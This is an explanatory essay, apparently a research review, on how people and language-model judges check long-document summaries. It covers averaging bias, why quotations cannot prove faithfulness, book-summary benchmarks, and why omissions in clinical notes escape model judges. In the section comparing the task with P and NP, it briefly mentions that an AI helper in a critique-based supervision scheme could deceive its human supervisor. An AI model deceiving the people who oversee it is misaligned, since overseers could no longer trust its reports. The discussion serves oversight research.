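Chandak and colleagues also compared the two skills in models, using exam questions and competition mathematics. The models were about as accurate at verifying as at generating, and the smaller models did worse at verifying. However, the researchers showed each model the possible answers one at a time and gave credit only if it accepted the right one and rejected all the others. With ten options, a model that judges each one correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently, would get full credit on only 60 per cent of questions (0.95¹⁰).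 The models may therefore be considerably better at judging a single answer than at generating one, despite the similar scores.

### When checkers don't do all the work

Checking every claim against a long document is slow enough that researchers often leave it out. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on systems that write summaries of 150 words or more. In 101 of them, nobody evaluated any summaries by hand, and 17 others included human evaluation of short summaries only. Twenty papers described such evaluation as expensive, difficult or slow.

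One shortcut is to judge the whole summary instead of each claim. Krishna and colleagues took ratings from an earlier study in which people had scored whole story summaries for faithfulness on a 100-point scale. Ratings of the same summary had an average standard deviation of 18.5 points. When they had people judge each clause of those summaries and averaged the results, the standard deviation fell to 6.8. Both methods ranked the summarizing systems in the same order, so overall ratings are of some use for comparing systems, but they are a poor guide to any one summary.

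Another shortcut is to check a random sample of the claims. Scores based on half the clauses correlated well with scores based on all of them (between 0.78 and 0.89, where 1 would mean the same ranking). Sampling worked because the summaries contained many errors. The bridge summary has only one false claim among eleven, so a checker who samples five will miss it 55 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people who judge a summary as a whole follow the rule that one unsupported sentence makes it unfaithful. They suspected that people approve a summary if most of its sentences are right, which they call averaging bias. Four of the bridge summary's five sentences are faithful, so a checker with this bias would probably approve it.

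They had five open models, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, judge every sentence in four benchmarks separately. The benchmarks are collections of texts already labeled faithful or unfaithful. For each text, they combined a model's verdicts in two ways. The strict score is 1 if every sentence passes and 0 otherwise. The average score is the share of sentences that pass. For the bridge summary, an accurate judge would give a strict score of 0 and an average score of 0.8. If people follow the rule, their verdicts should correlate better with the strict score than with the average score.

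| Benchmark | Texts | Correlation with people's verdicts, largest judge (strict / average) | Judges for which the average correlated better | Approved texts that all five judges faulted | Faulted sentences that a reviewer confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 / 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
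| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.39 / 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The last two columns come from a separate check. Zhang and colleagues called a summary suspicious if people had approved it but all five models found fault with at least one sentence. They then reviewed up to 25 suspicious summaries from each benchmark by hand.

The result looks strong on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, but those two benchmarks are the least informative about how people check summaries. Most of AggreFact-Other consists of answers to questions and other claims, and the reviewer could not label 54 per cent of a sample of its sentences, largely because the software had split them into fragments. In HaluEval, nobody checked the summaries. HaluEval assumed that the reference summaries published with news articles were faithful and had ChatGPT write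 unfaithful ones. The errors the reviewer found there show that this assumption was sometimes wrong, not that checkers average.

On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, which contain summaries that people did evaluate, the average score did better for only three of the five judges, and most of the differences are smaller than the margins of error. Zhang and colleagues reply that a large bias can produce only a small difference. In their simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the gap between the two correlations was only 0.03 even when 60 per cent of verdicts followed the average. So the small gaps don't rule out averaging, but they aren't evidence for it either.

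Few approved summaries in these two sets were suspicious. On AggreFact-CNN, this may be partly because people marked individual errors in several of its source datasets, and the benchmark's creators counted any marked error against the summary, which leaves little room for averaging. On DiverSumm, at least three of the five confirmed errors were stray boilerplate that a checker might reasonably ignore, such as a note that a government report would be updated as events warranted.

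Another weakness of the method is that one false alarm by a judge turns the strict score to 0 but lowers the average only a little, so an error-prone judge could make people look biased when they aren't. Zhang and colleagues calculated that their reasoning holds if judges err on fewer than 17.5 per cent of sentences on AggreFact-CNN, 32.2 per cent on AggreFact-Other, and half on the other two. They then estimated the judges' error rates by labelling sentences from 100 summaries themselves, and report that the rates are safely below these limits. Their best estimates are, but the margins of error in their appendix extend past the limit for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN and for three of the five on AggreFact-Other.

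I find a smaller follow-up more convincing. It used two other datasets of people's verdicts on single sentences, and the researchers had a model split each sentence into facts, about five on average. For every judge on both datasets, the average of the facts' scores correlated better with people's verdicts than one score for the whole sentence did. All five judges found an unsupported fact in 13.9 per cent of the sentences people had approved in one dataset and 9.8 per cent in the other. The reviewer checked ten of these cases from each dataset and confirmed four from the first and five from the second, which suggests that roughly one approved sentence in twenty contains an error. That estimate could be well off because so few cases were reviewed.

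None of this shows whether checkers miss errors or notice them and let them pass. Zhang and colleagues suspect that checkers form a general impression because checking every part is tiring. But a checker who notices a wrong resolution number in a summary and decides it doesn't matter gives the same verdict as one who never looked. Checkers who dismiss errors would need stricter instructions, while those who miss them would need more time.

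Some of Lai and colleagues' participants described relying on the summaries they were given. One said that the summaries had discouraged them from working out the main points themselves, so they deferred to what was there and made a few edits.

### The checker who already knows the source

An expert who already knows the source can check a summary much faster than the writer can write it. The engineer who led the bridge inspection would see at once that the bearing claim is wrong and the lorry ban is missing. On the assumed figures, she needs only the 5 minutes for comparing, about a fifth of the writer's 24 minutes.

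Checking gets faster once the checker has taken in the material. Krishna and colleagues' annotators took a median of 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses of a summary, against 41 seconds per clause overall, which the researchers attribute to growing familiarity with the source and the summary. In *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues, 2021), evaluators listened to mock medical consultations and then corrected notes that a program had generated, which was faster than writing the notes from scratch. The study was small, with three physicians according to Lai and colleagues, but its result fits this pattern.

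However, the lead engineer did her reading earlier, and it took far more than 17 minutes if she wrote the report. She could write the summary herself in 7 minutes, so checking someone else's takes her 71 per cent as long. Most of the apparent advantage of checking comes from comparing someone who has done the reading with someone who hasn't.

Chandak and colleagues found something similar when models graded mathematics. A model with 1.7 billion parameters that was given the correct answers agreed almost perfectly with the true grades, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A model with 671 billion parameters that had to grade without the answers scored 0.72. The small model did not have to solve the problems itself. Knowing the source also helps someone check a summary, but less mechanically, because a summary has no single correct answer to match.

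Having already read the source helps most when one person checks many summaries of it. An engineer who reads the bridge report once and then checks ten summaries takes 67 minutes, or under 7 minutes per summary. Ten writers who each read the report would take 240 minutes in total. The engineer could also write down the key points once and reuse the list. A model can do the equivalent by storing its processing of the source. If reusing stored text costs a tenth as much as reading it afresh, the ten-token check of the bridge summary costs about 12 per cent as much as writing the summary.

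Even an expert in bridges needs to have read this report to check its summary. An engineer from another firm knows what a load test involves and may wonder whether a single test is enough, but she can't know that the gauge was faulty. Even the lead engineer, if she last read the report a year ago, might remember the result and forget that it was withdrawn. Often there is nobody to ask who already knows the document. People who attended a meeting can check its minutes quickly, but someone who asks a model to summarize 4,000 words usually does so because they haven't read them.

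## Why can a quotation not prove that a summary is right?

A quotation proves that certain words appear in the source, but a summary's claim must be faithful to the whole source. Suppose a council officer doubts the bridge summary's claim that the north bearing passed its load test, and the writer quotes paragraph 6 in reply. The quotation is genuine, but the engineers withdraw the result in paragraph 31.

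Even a summary made entirely of quotations can mislead. For *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) collected 1,600 summaries that 16 programs had made by copying sentences or parts of sentences from 100 news articles. People checked the summaries for five kinds of problem and found at least one in 30.3 per cent of them. Most of the problems were missing context, such as a "he" or a "but" copied without the sentence it depended on, which confuse a reader more than they deceive. In 3.9 per cent of the summaries, a word such as "that" no longer meant what it had meant in the article. Another 1.1 per cent joined passages in a way that implied something false, and 4.9 per cent misled in other ways.

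These programs are old, and current models mostly write their own sentences. But copied text contains no invented wording, so every one of these problems came from what a program left out or how it joined the pieces. The program that copied the first three sentences of each article caused the fewest problems, presumably because neighbouring sentences give each other context.

### What the checker has to combine

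Non-local errors differ in what a checker has to set beside the matching passage before the error shows.

With the bearing, it is a later correction. Corrections are easy to miss because the earlier passage usually gives no hint of them. The same thing happens between documents, when a newer one replaces an older one that people still cite. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether model judges notice this, using 48 replacements from the index of technical standards for the internet. Judges with a correct record of the replacements caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted the entries for 24 of the replacements, and the judges did worse than they had with no record at all:

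| Judge | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

So the models could often work out from the texts that a document was out of date, but many stopped doing so when a list seemed to give the answer. When warned that the record was incomplete, the first three models again caught most of the documents they had stopped catching. The warning also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. A matching quotation may have a similar effect on someone checking a summary, since it also seems to give the answer, though the experiment did not test that.

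A claim can also depend on a condition that the source states elsewhere. Suppose the engineers had added, in paragraph 35, that their £60,000 estimate assumes the council will close the bridge for a fortnight. The summary's last sentence would still match the paragraph that gives the figure, but a council that relied on it and planned to keep the bridge open would budget too little.

Some errors change who or what a word refers to. One article in the study by Zhang, Wan and Bansal explains that most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest, and that they leave thousands of pounds of rubbish behind. The article says "that's why" an Indian army team plans to go up and collect it. One program copied the sentences about the climbers' failure and the army team but left out the rubbish, so "that" now refers to the failure. Another program put the fragment "More than 200 climbers have died" before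 "to clean up the trash", which wrongly suggests that they died cleaning it up.

Models that write their own sentences make similar mistakes when they merge details. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) gives the example of an article about the death of the world's oldest person, a few weeks after her 117th birthday. The article says she was born on March 5, 1898, but the summary said that she "has died on March 5, 1898". A checker who looked up the death and the date separately would find both in the article.

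Claims about the source as a whole are even harder to match with a passage. If the bridge summary said "Most inspectors agreed that the deck is sound", a quotation from one inspector would prove only that one inspector thought so. The checker would need to know how many inspectors there were and what each thought.

Finally, a summary can mislead through emphasis even if each of its statements is accurate. Suppose the bridge summary had described drains and railings for 80 words and then ended with "Lorries should not use the bridge." A hurried reader might still conclude that the main problem was mud. In the news study, two annotators objected to a summary of an eating contest because it could make readers think that football players and professional wrestlers had won. People can reasonably disagree about emphasis, and quoting a single passage will not settle the matter.

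Several passages combined can also support a claim that no single passage supports. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses the invented claim that a company bought two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. One text mentions the first purchase, another mentions the second, and a third explains that the company's purchases that year were aimed at healthcare. The three texts support the claim only when combined, so a checker who insisted on a single matching quotation would reject a faithful claim.

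### Summaries of whole books

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of faithfulness in summaries of whole books. To avoid paying people to read, the study recruited 14 annotators who had already read recent novels (and one work of history) for pleasure. Five models, all since replaced by newer ones, each summarized 26 of these books, and GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. The annotators marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, explained their decision and quoted evidence from the book. Checking the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours, even for someone who had already read it.

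Only 4 of the 130 summaries were entirely faithful, although a footnote in the paper gives 5. The figures for single claims look better. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the five models, had 91 per cent of its claims marked faithful. But its summaries contained about 23 claims each, so if errors fell at random, only about 11 per cent of its summaries would be free of them (0.91²³). None was entirely faithful, but the model completed only 24, so this may be chance.

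The researchers studied 205 of the unfaithful claims more closely and found that the book directly contradicted 36.8 per cent of them. For example, one summary described a character's "brief affair" with a man she was married to in the book. For another 50.2 per cent, the annotator had to infer from the story that the claim was wrong. Most of the rest depended on a subjective judgement or on information from outside the book.

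In this analysis of unfaithful claims, annotators' quotations covered every part of their reasoning only 51.6 per cent of the time. Where quotations were missing, the annotator had often found nothing in the book that bore on the point either way. For example, one summary claimed that a character confronted the narrator of the novel *Yellowface* about a stolen manuscript. The annotator rejected this because the confrontation never happens, and no passage in a novel records that something never happens. Even where the quotations matched the reasoning, they often gave too little context for someone who had not read the book. An annotator who had to support claims about writing style remarked that "an accurate citation would be the whole book".

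Kim and colleagues think that collecting enough evidence for every claim would have made the annotators' task much harder and sometimes impossible, so more determined annotators might not always have found better quotations. To test how useful the quotations were to a model, they gave model judges different amounts of evidence for 654 faithful and 69 unfaithful claims about seven of the shorter books, and measured how well the judges recognized the unfaithful ones. The score combines the share of unfaithful claims that the judge caught with the share of claims it flagged that were in fact unfaithful, and a perfect score is 1.

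| What the judge saw | Judge | Score on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.167 |
| Five passages from a keyword search | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.249 |
| The annotators' quotations | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.259 |
| The entire book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.386 |
| The entire book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.582 |

Quotations picked by a person who had read the whole book helped the judge less than the book itself did, partly because many quotations had only "he" or "she" where the claim used a name. The scores are rough because they rest on 69 unfaithful claims, but even the best judge was too unreliable to replace the annotators. The two models seemed to do worst when the evidence was scattered. About 75 per cent of the unfaithful claims they wrongly accepted could be checked only by combining several parts of the book, compared with 62.8 per cent of all unfaithful claims in the seven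 books.

The checks were also expensive. Judging the 723 claims against entire books cost about $720 with GPT-4 Turbo and $1,070 with Claude 3 Opus. At roughly 24 claims per summary, checking a summary cost $24 to $36, compared with $2 or $3 to write it with the same model. Most of the cost came from sending the whole book again for every claim.

### A newer test on books

The nearest successor comes from Metropolitansky and Larson at Microsoft, who generated new summaries for 22 of the same books and checked 734 claims from them. They gave two models the whole book and one claim at a time. GPT-4.1 Mini accepted nearly every faithful claim, but caught only 17.7 per cent of the unsupported ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 31.2 per cent. (The percentages fit a total of 96 unsupported claims, which would make it 17 and 30 of them.)

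Their own method, VeriTrail, searches differently. Programs usually summarize a book in stages, first condensing chunks of it and then merging the results. To check a claim, VeriTrail starts from the texts used in the final stage and works back towards the book. At each stage, a model picks out every sentence that strongly suggests the claim is true or false, then judges the claim on all of this evidence together. The search stops early if the model finds, a set number of times in a row, that the claim is not fully supported.

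| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Alarms that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini with the whole book | 17.7% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the whole book | 31.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o with the 15 most similar passages | 69.8% | 39.6% |
| VeriTrail with GPT-4o, stopping after three such verdicts | 70.8% | 75.6% |
| VeriTrail with GPT-4o, stopping after one | 86.5% | 44.1% |

These results seem to contradict the earlier study, where a judge did better with the entire book than with selected passages. The two are hard to compare, because they used different models as judges, and a model that reads only a few passages is quick to reject claims whose support lies elsewhere. It catches more unsupported claims that way, but about 60 per cent of the claims it flagged were in fact supported. The safest conclusion is that a model given the whole source may not use all of it. Nobody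 seems to have repeated either test with models released in 2026, which may well do much better.

### Counting the passages that a proof needs

Suppose the council officer will look at nothing except the summary and whatever evidence someone hands her. A *certificate* is a small piece of evidence that proves a verdict to a person in this position. For verdicts about a text, its size is the number of passages she must see to be sure. (Computer scientists call a similar count "certificate complexity".)

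The writer can prove the statement "Some paragraph reports that the bearing passed its load test" by handing over just one of the 40 paragraphs, paragraph 6. To prove "No paragraph withdraws that result," the writer would have to hand over all 40.

The officer has to read all 40 paragraphs, however clever she is. Suppose two versions of the bridge report are identical except for one paragraph. In one version, that paragraph describes the weather during the inspection, and in the other, the engineers use it to withdraw the bearing result. An officer who has read only the other 39 paragraphs has seen the same words in both cases, so she has to give the same verdict on both, and one of those verdicts will be wrong.

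The amount of reading needed is reversed for someone trying to prove the statements false. They must read all 40 paragraphs to show that none reports a pass, but only paragraph 31 to show that the engineers withdrew the result.

Quotations can prove a claim about a majority only if the reader also knows the total. Suppose nine inspectors each give an opinion of the deck in a separate paragraph. Quoting five paragraphs that call it sound proves that most of the inspectors thought so, provided the officer knows there were nine. If no paragraph lists the team, she has to read the whole report to find that out.

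Someone who can accept a small risk of error might hope to read less. Suppose a checker reads paragraphs at random, and exactly one of the 40 contradicts the summary. That paragraph is equally likely to be anywhere, so reading 10 finds it 25 per cent of the time (10 ÷ 40). To find it 95 per cent of the time, she has to read 38. Sampling works better when several paragraphs would each reveal the problem:

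| Paragraphs that contradict the summary | Chance that 10 random paragraphs include at least one | Paragraphs to read for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 38 |
| 2 | 44% | 31 |
| 4 | 70% | 21 |

Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to catch a summary that misrepresents a report's overall meaning, but it often won't catch one that leaves out a single correction.

A checker could search the report for "bearing" instead of reading at random, and would probably find paragraphs 6 and 31 within seconds if the engineers used the word again when they withdrew the result. If they wrote instead that "readings from the second gauge should be disregarded", the search would miss it, and the checker would also need the paragraph that records which gauge they used on the north bearing. So an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the report contains no contradiction.

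### What makes a whole summary good

A good summary has to meet three conditions:

- For every claim in the summary, there is a passage in the source, or a set of passages, that supports it.
- For every claim in the summary and every passage in the source, the passage does not undo the claim.
- For every point in the source that the reader needs, there is a claim in the summary that conveys it.

A requirement that applies to every claim in the bridge summary takes little work to meet, because there are only eleven claims, but one that applies to every passage or every point in the source takes much more, because it covers all 40 paragraphs.

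To show that a summary is bad, someone needs to break only one condition. How much evidence that takes depends on the fault:

| Fault | Paragraphs needed to prove that the summary has it | Paragraphs needed to prove that the summary is free of it |
|---|---|---|
| The source undoes a claim | 1 | 40 |
| The summary omits a point its reader needs | 1 | 40 |
| Nothing in the source supports a claim | 40 | Up to 11, if one paragraph supports each claim |

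The last row is the case that quotations are good for. If the writer supplies a supporting passage for each of the eleven claims, the officer can be sure that the writer did not invent any of them, and she has read at most about a quarter of the report. She still knows nothing about the other two faults, and the bridge summary has both. (Omissions are the purest case, because there is no claim to attach a quotation to.)

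So it usually takes little evidence to show that a summary is wrong, but much more to show that it is right. Invented claims are the exception among errors, because proving that the source never mentions something means going through all of it. The *Yellowface* annotator had this problem. A checker can avoid it by rejecting any claim the writer can't support. This is sensible, but she will also reject some true claims whose support is spread thinly over many passages.

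How often the exception matters depends on the writer. Durmus and colleagues found that contradictions were more common in models trained on one collection of news summaries, while invented information was more common in models trained on another, whose summaries reworded the articles much more. Current models write differently, so the balance has probably changed.

A short disproof is quick to check only after someone has found it. The report takes 17 minutes to read, and paragraph 31 takes about 25 seconds of that. Someone who has the critique "The engineers withdraw the bearing result in paragraph 31" can confirm it almost at once, while someone who reads from the beginning without it reaches that paragraph after about 13 minutes. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) reports that people labelling summaries spent more time locating the relevant passages than on any other part of the work.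 The researchers built a tool that highlighted relevant text when an annotator selected a summary sentence.

Suppose the engineers had repeated the load test with a working gauge and reported in paragraph 37 that the bearing passed. The summary would then be right about the bearing, and the disproof from paragraph 31 would be wrong. To be certain that the disproof holds, the officer would again have to look at every paragraph, this time to check that the engineers did not later restore the result. In practice she can ask the writer to respond. If the writer can point to paragraph 37, she can settle the matter by reading it, which takes another 25 seconds. If the writer can't point to such a paragraph, she has good reason to accept the disproof.

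### What automatic scorers look for

Many automatic scorers for long documents test only for support. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, describe a common design. For each sentence of the summary, a program finds the K sentences in the source that resemble it most and takes a short snippet around each one. A scorer rates how well each snippet supports the summary sentence, and the program keeps the highest rating:

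score(sentence) = max over the K snippets of rating(sentence, snippet)

Taking the maximum score amounts to checking whether any passage supports the sentence. Suppose the search finds both paragraph 6 and paragraph 31, and the scorer correctly gives them 0.95 and 0.05 as support for the bearing claim. The sentence scores 0.95, because the low score for paragraph 31, which withdraws the claim, doesn't affect the maximum.

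Keeping the lowest rating would not solve the problem. A snippet about the bearing's manufacturer would also get a low rating, because it doesn't support the claim, and the program would then reject claims that nothing contradicts. A scorer has to distinguish passages that are about something else from passages that contradict the claim, and treat any contradiction as serious. VeriTrail comes closer to this because it collects evidence for and against a claim before reaching a verdict.

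Mujahid and colleagues tested six scorers on summaries of science fiction stories, European human rights judgments and computer science papers. They rewrote the summaries in seven ways that kept them accurate, such as paraphrasing them or replacing a statement with an equivalent negative one. A reliable scorer should give the same score before and after, but the scores from all six changed to some degree, and several did poorly on the negative statements. The scores were also less reliable for claims that resembled many parts of the source, as sentences that condense a lot of material typically do. Longer snippets of the source helped in some subjects.

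The formula implies that these scorers can approve a claim that a later passage undoes, but the experiment does not show how often they would, because every rewrite kept the original meaning. Longer snippets would not help with the bearing claim unless they spanned 25 paragraphs.

### How far the comparison with P and NP goes

The pattern of short disproofs without short proofs has a counterpart in the theory of P and NP. In an appendix to their paper, Saunders and colleagues use that theory to argue that critiques are a natural way to help people supervise AI. They treat the person as a computer that has to finish in reasonable time and the model as one with unlimited power, and ask which problems the two can solve together. The answer depends on what the person does:

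| What the person does | What this can reach, in the analogy |
|---|---|
| Shows the model how to answer | P, because the person has to solve the problem |
| Judges the model's answers | NP, where a right answer is quick to check, and co-NP, where a "no" has a proof that is quick to check |
| Judges critiques of the answers | Problems of the form "there is an answer to which no valid critique exists" |
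| Judges critiques of critiques | One level higher again |

Computer scientists call this ladder the polynomial hierarchy. Each level adds another "there is" or "for every". Saunders and colleagues point out that a person on the third row only has to judge whether a particular critique is right, not the whole answer.

In this scheme, "Is this summary good?" resembles a co-NP problem, because when the answer is no, a passage can usually prove it. "Write a good summary" resembles the third row, because it asks for a summary with no valid critique. The exchange about paragraphs 31 and 37 belongs on the fourth row, because the writer answers a critique by criticizing it. According to the appendix, a single helper can also deceive in ways that a second helper can expose. A writer who chooses all the quotations is a single helper with no reason to choose paragraph 31.

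The analogy holds only in form, though. The theory deals with problems that seem to require a search nobody could finish, like the student housing example, where there are about 10⁹⁶ ways to choose the hundred students. A short proof replaces that search.

Everything in the bridge report is within reach in that sense. A checker who compares each of the eleven claims with each of the 40 paragraphs makes 440 comparisons. If an error appeared only when she read three paragraphs together, there would be 9,880 sets of three, and she would not have to go through them one by one if she remembered what she had read. (Someone could write a source whose implications were as hard to work out as a logic puzzle, but inspection reports and meeting minutes are rarely like that.) The time it takes to read a text grows in proportion to its length, so under the theory, checking a summary is in P with the easy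 problems, and reading forty paragraphs counts as just as easy as reading one.

The theory explains which verdicts have short evidence, but it can't measure how much effort that evidence saves. The number of passages a reader has to check is a better measure, since reading one paragraph instead of forty saves most of the work. The gap between supporting claims and ruling out a withdrawal also widens as the report gets longer. Supporting eleven claims takes about eleven quotations whether the report has 40 paragraphs or 400, but checking that it never withdraws a claim means reading every paragraph.

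## Why are omissions so hard to notice?

A checker can read all 40 paragraphs of the bridge report and still not notice that the summary leaves out the lorry ban, because nothing in the summary points to it. She will notice the omission only if she already expects the summary to mention the ban.

To notice that a point is missing, the checker has to decide for herself which points the council needs, as the writer did, and then look for each one in the summary. If this takes her three minutes, she loses the two minutes she would have saved by checking instead of writing. She skips only the work of putting the points into words.

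A checker could skip the list too and just ask whether anything seems to be missing. Several experiments have measured how well language models find omissions this way.

### Spotting removed lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested a very simple version of the problem. They deleted about a tenth of a document's lines, gave a model both versions and asked it to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). The two versions together averaged about 5,000 tokens, slightly less than the bridge report. The task requires no judgement about which lines matter, and a short program could do it perfectly by comparing the two texts.

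The score runs from 0 to 100 and falls both when a model overlooks a missing line and when it lists a line that is still there. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the 14 models, scoring 71.2 when it could reason before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6, also with reasoning, and GPT-4.1 scored 49.3 without it. Mixtral 8x7B scored 14.7, although it is perfect at finding a planted sentence in a text of the same length.

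Three of the models also did the reverse task, in which the researchers added lines from a Harry Potter text instead of deleting any:

| Task | Model | Poems | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the added lines | All three models | About 99 | 86 or more |
| Find the removed lines | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 35.7 |
| Find the removed lines | GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2 | 31.3 |
| Find the removed lines | Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 29.0 |

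The difference is large, but the comparison is a little unfair. A line from Harry Potter looks out of place in an old poem or a piece of code, so a model could pick it out without comparing the two versions, but removing a line often leaves a text that still reads well.

Fu and colleagues deleted between none and half of each document and found that models did worse when fewer lines were missing, especially for poems and numbers. They suggest that heavy deletion tends to remove neighbouring lines, so a model can recite a long missing stretch without the interruptions that scattered gaps cause.

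Part of this pattern may come from the scoring method. Suppose a model always finds 70 per cent of the missing lines and wrongly lists 5 per cent of the lines that are still there. On a 100-line poem, it scores 65 if 10 lines are missing and 80 if 50 are missing. The model is no better at the task in the second case, but its score rises because there are more right answers to outweigh its false alarms.

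The bridge summary leaves out about 3,900 of the report's 4,000 words, and nearly all of those omissions are appropriate. The checker has to find one omission that matters among hundreds that don't. *AbsenceBench* doesn't test this task, which differs from finding a gap in an otherwise complete text.

### The explanation from attention

These models are all transformers, which process each token using a mechanism called attention. Attention compares the token with others in the input and draws information from the ones that match best. Fu and colleagues propose that removed text is hard to notice because, unlike added text, it leaves no tokens in the edited version for attention to match.

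In one test, models scored higher at identifying deleted lines when a marker showed where each line had been. With the words "missing line" in angle brackets, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5 to 52.1 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. A row of ten underscores also helped, but less.

These gains are consistent with the explanation but don't establish it. Markers show the model how many gaps there are and where, which would help any reader, whatever the cause of the difficulty. The researchers did not examine the models' attention directly. In principle, attention could also find a missing line, but the model would have to go through the original and notice which lines have no match in the edited version.

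The reasoning models seem to do something like this. While thinking, they typically wrote several times as much text as the original document contained, and Fu and colleagues suspect that they were reconstructing it. This was slow and helped only a little, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 63.6 to 71.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 66.9 to 69.6.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. A brief search found no scores on the original task for models released in 2026, which may well do much better. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) reuses the benchmark's framework but asks models to find added lines. Fu and colleagues warn that even a perfect score would not show that a model can handle omissions in general, because their test covers only exact wording. A summary rewords its source, so a checker has to notice that an idea is missing.

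### Model judges and clinical notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this harder version. Some doctors now use AI scribes, which are programs that turn a conversation with a patient into a clinical note. Three published audits that the researchers cite attribute between 54 and 86 per cent of all errors in such notes to omission. The usual automatic check is a model judge that reads the transcript and the note and reports any problems. (The lead author gives an address at Composo, and the team's own commercial judge was among those in the test.)

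To test whether a judge can detect an omission, the researchers needed notes known to lack a particular fact. They could not use the clinicians' notes from two public collections of consultations, because their audit found that all 98 differed materially from the transcripts. In one collection, 56 per cent of the discrepancies were missing facts.

The researchers extracted a list of facts from each transcript, had models audit the list, and repaired the clinician's note until it contained every fact listed. They then paired the repaired note with copies that each had one change. Across 112 consultations, this produced 293 pairs in which the copy lacked a fact and 202 in which it had an added or altered one.

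They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below its clean twin, counting a tie as half. On this measure 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. In practice nobody has a clean twin to compare with, so they also measured how often a judge flagged a single note. Their eight basic designs varied what they asked the judge to check, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked once or eight times. Three of them show the range:

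| What the judge did | Ranked the clean note higher, added or altered fact | Ranked the clean note higher, missing fact | Notes with a missing fact that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy, one yes-or-no verdict | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Checked accuracy and completeness, one yes-or-no verdict | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Checked accuracy and completeness, average of eight scores | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

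The judge that looked only for inaccuracies could not tell the complete note from the incomplete one, because an omission is not an inaccuracy. When the instructions mentioned missing information, the yes-or-no judge flagged four times as many incomplete notes, but it also flagged almost a third of the complete ones, so it was not much better at telling them apart.

Some of the omissions the judges missed were serious. One note left out the patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and another left out a positive Murphy's sign, which is pain on examination that suggests an inflamed gallbladder. The best of the eight designs read each of these notes three times and never flagged either omission.

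Composo's judge missed most omissions even with reworded instructions. One line of the original instructions stated that omissions were not errors, and deleting it slightly reduced the share of omissions the judge caught. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised that share from 13.1 to 25.6 per cent, while the share of clean notes the judge flagged stayed at 12.1 per cent. An automatic search for better prompts found none that still did better on new consultations.

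The eight designs had no room to reason before answering, which may limit how far the result applies. When Fox and colleagues gave a plain judge a large reasoning budget, its ability to rank the complete note higher rose from 0.570 to 0.670 on a smaller set of pairs. It also got better at spotting added or altered facts, so the gap between the two abilities remained. A Gemini model did better than the main judge on single notes, catching 19.9 per cent of omissions while flagging 2.1 per cent of clean notes, but it was also worse at catching omissions than added or altered facts.

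### Asking about one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues improved detection by changing the question. They had a model list the facts established in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note. A judge then decided whether the note contained each fact. For the bridge report, the model would list everything of substance, including the lorry ban, and the judge would be asked, "Does the summary mention the lorry ban?" A judge can easily answer that because the question supplies the missing words.

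With this method, the judge ranked the complete note higher in 78.6% of cases, while the best of the eight designs did so in between 53.1% and 64.9% of the same pairs. Giving an ordinary judge a list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised its result only from 57.0% to 63.4%, about a third of the way to 78.6%. The rest of the gain came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact.

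Averaging the verdicts hides a single omission, since one missing fact in 38 lowers the average by less than three points. Complete notes averaged 95.3 per cent and incomplete ones 92.9, so no cut-off separated them well. Flagging any note that lacked a fact marked as critical on the list worked better. This caught 24.6 per cent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the clean ones.

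The search for better prompts also produced one that told the judge to list the facts and then check each of them. It seemed useless when the judge had no reasoning budget. With a large budget, it was the best method and caught 58.9 per cent of the critical omissions, but it caught only 36.9 per cent of omissions overall and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of clean notes.

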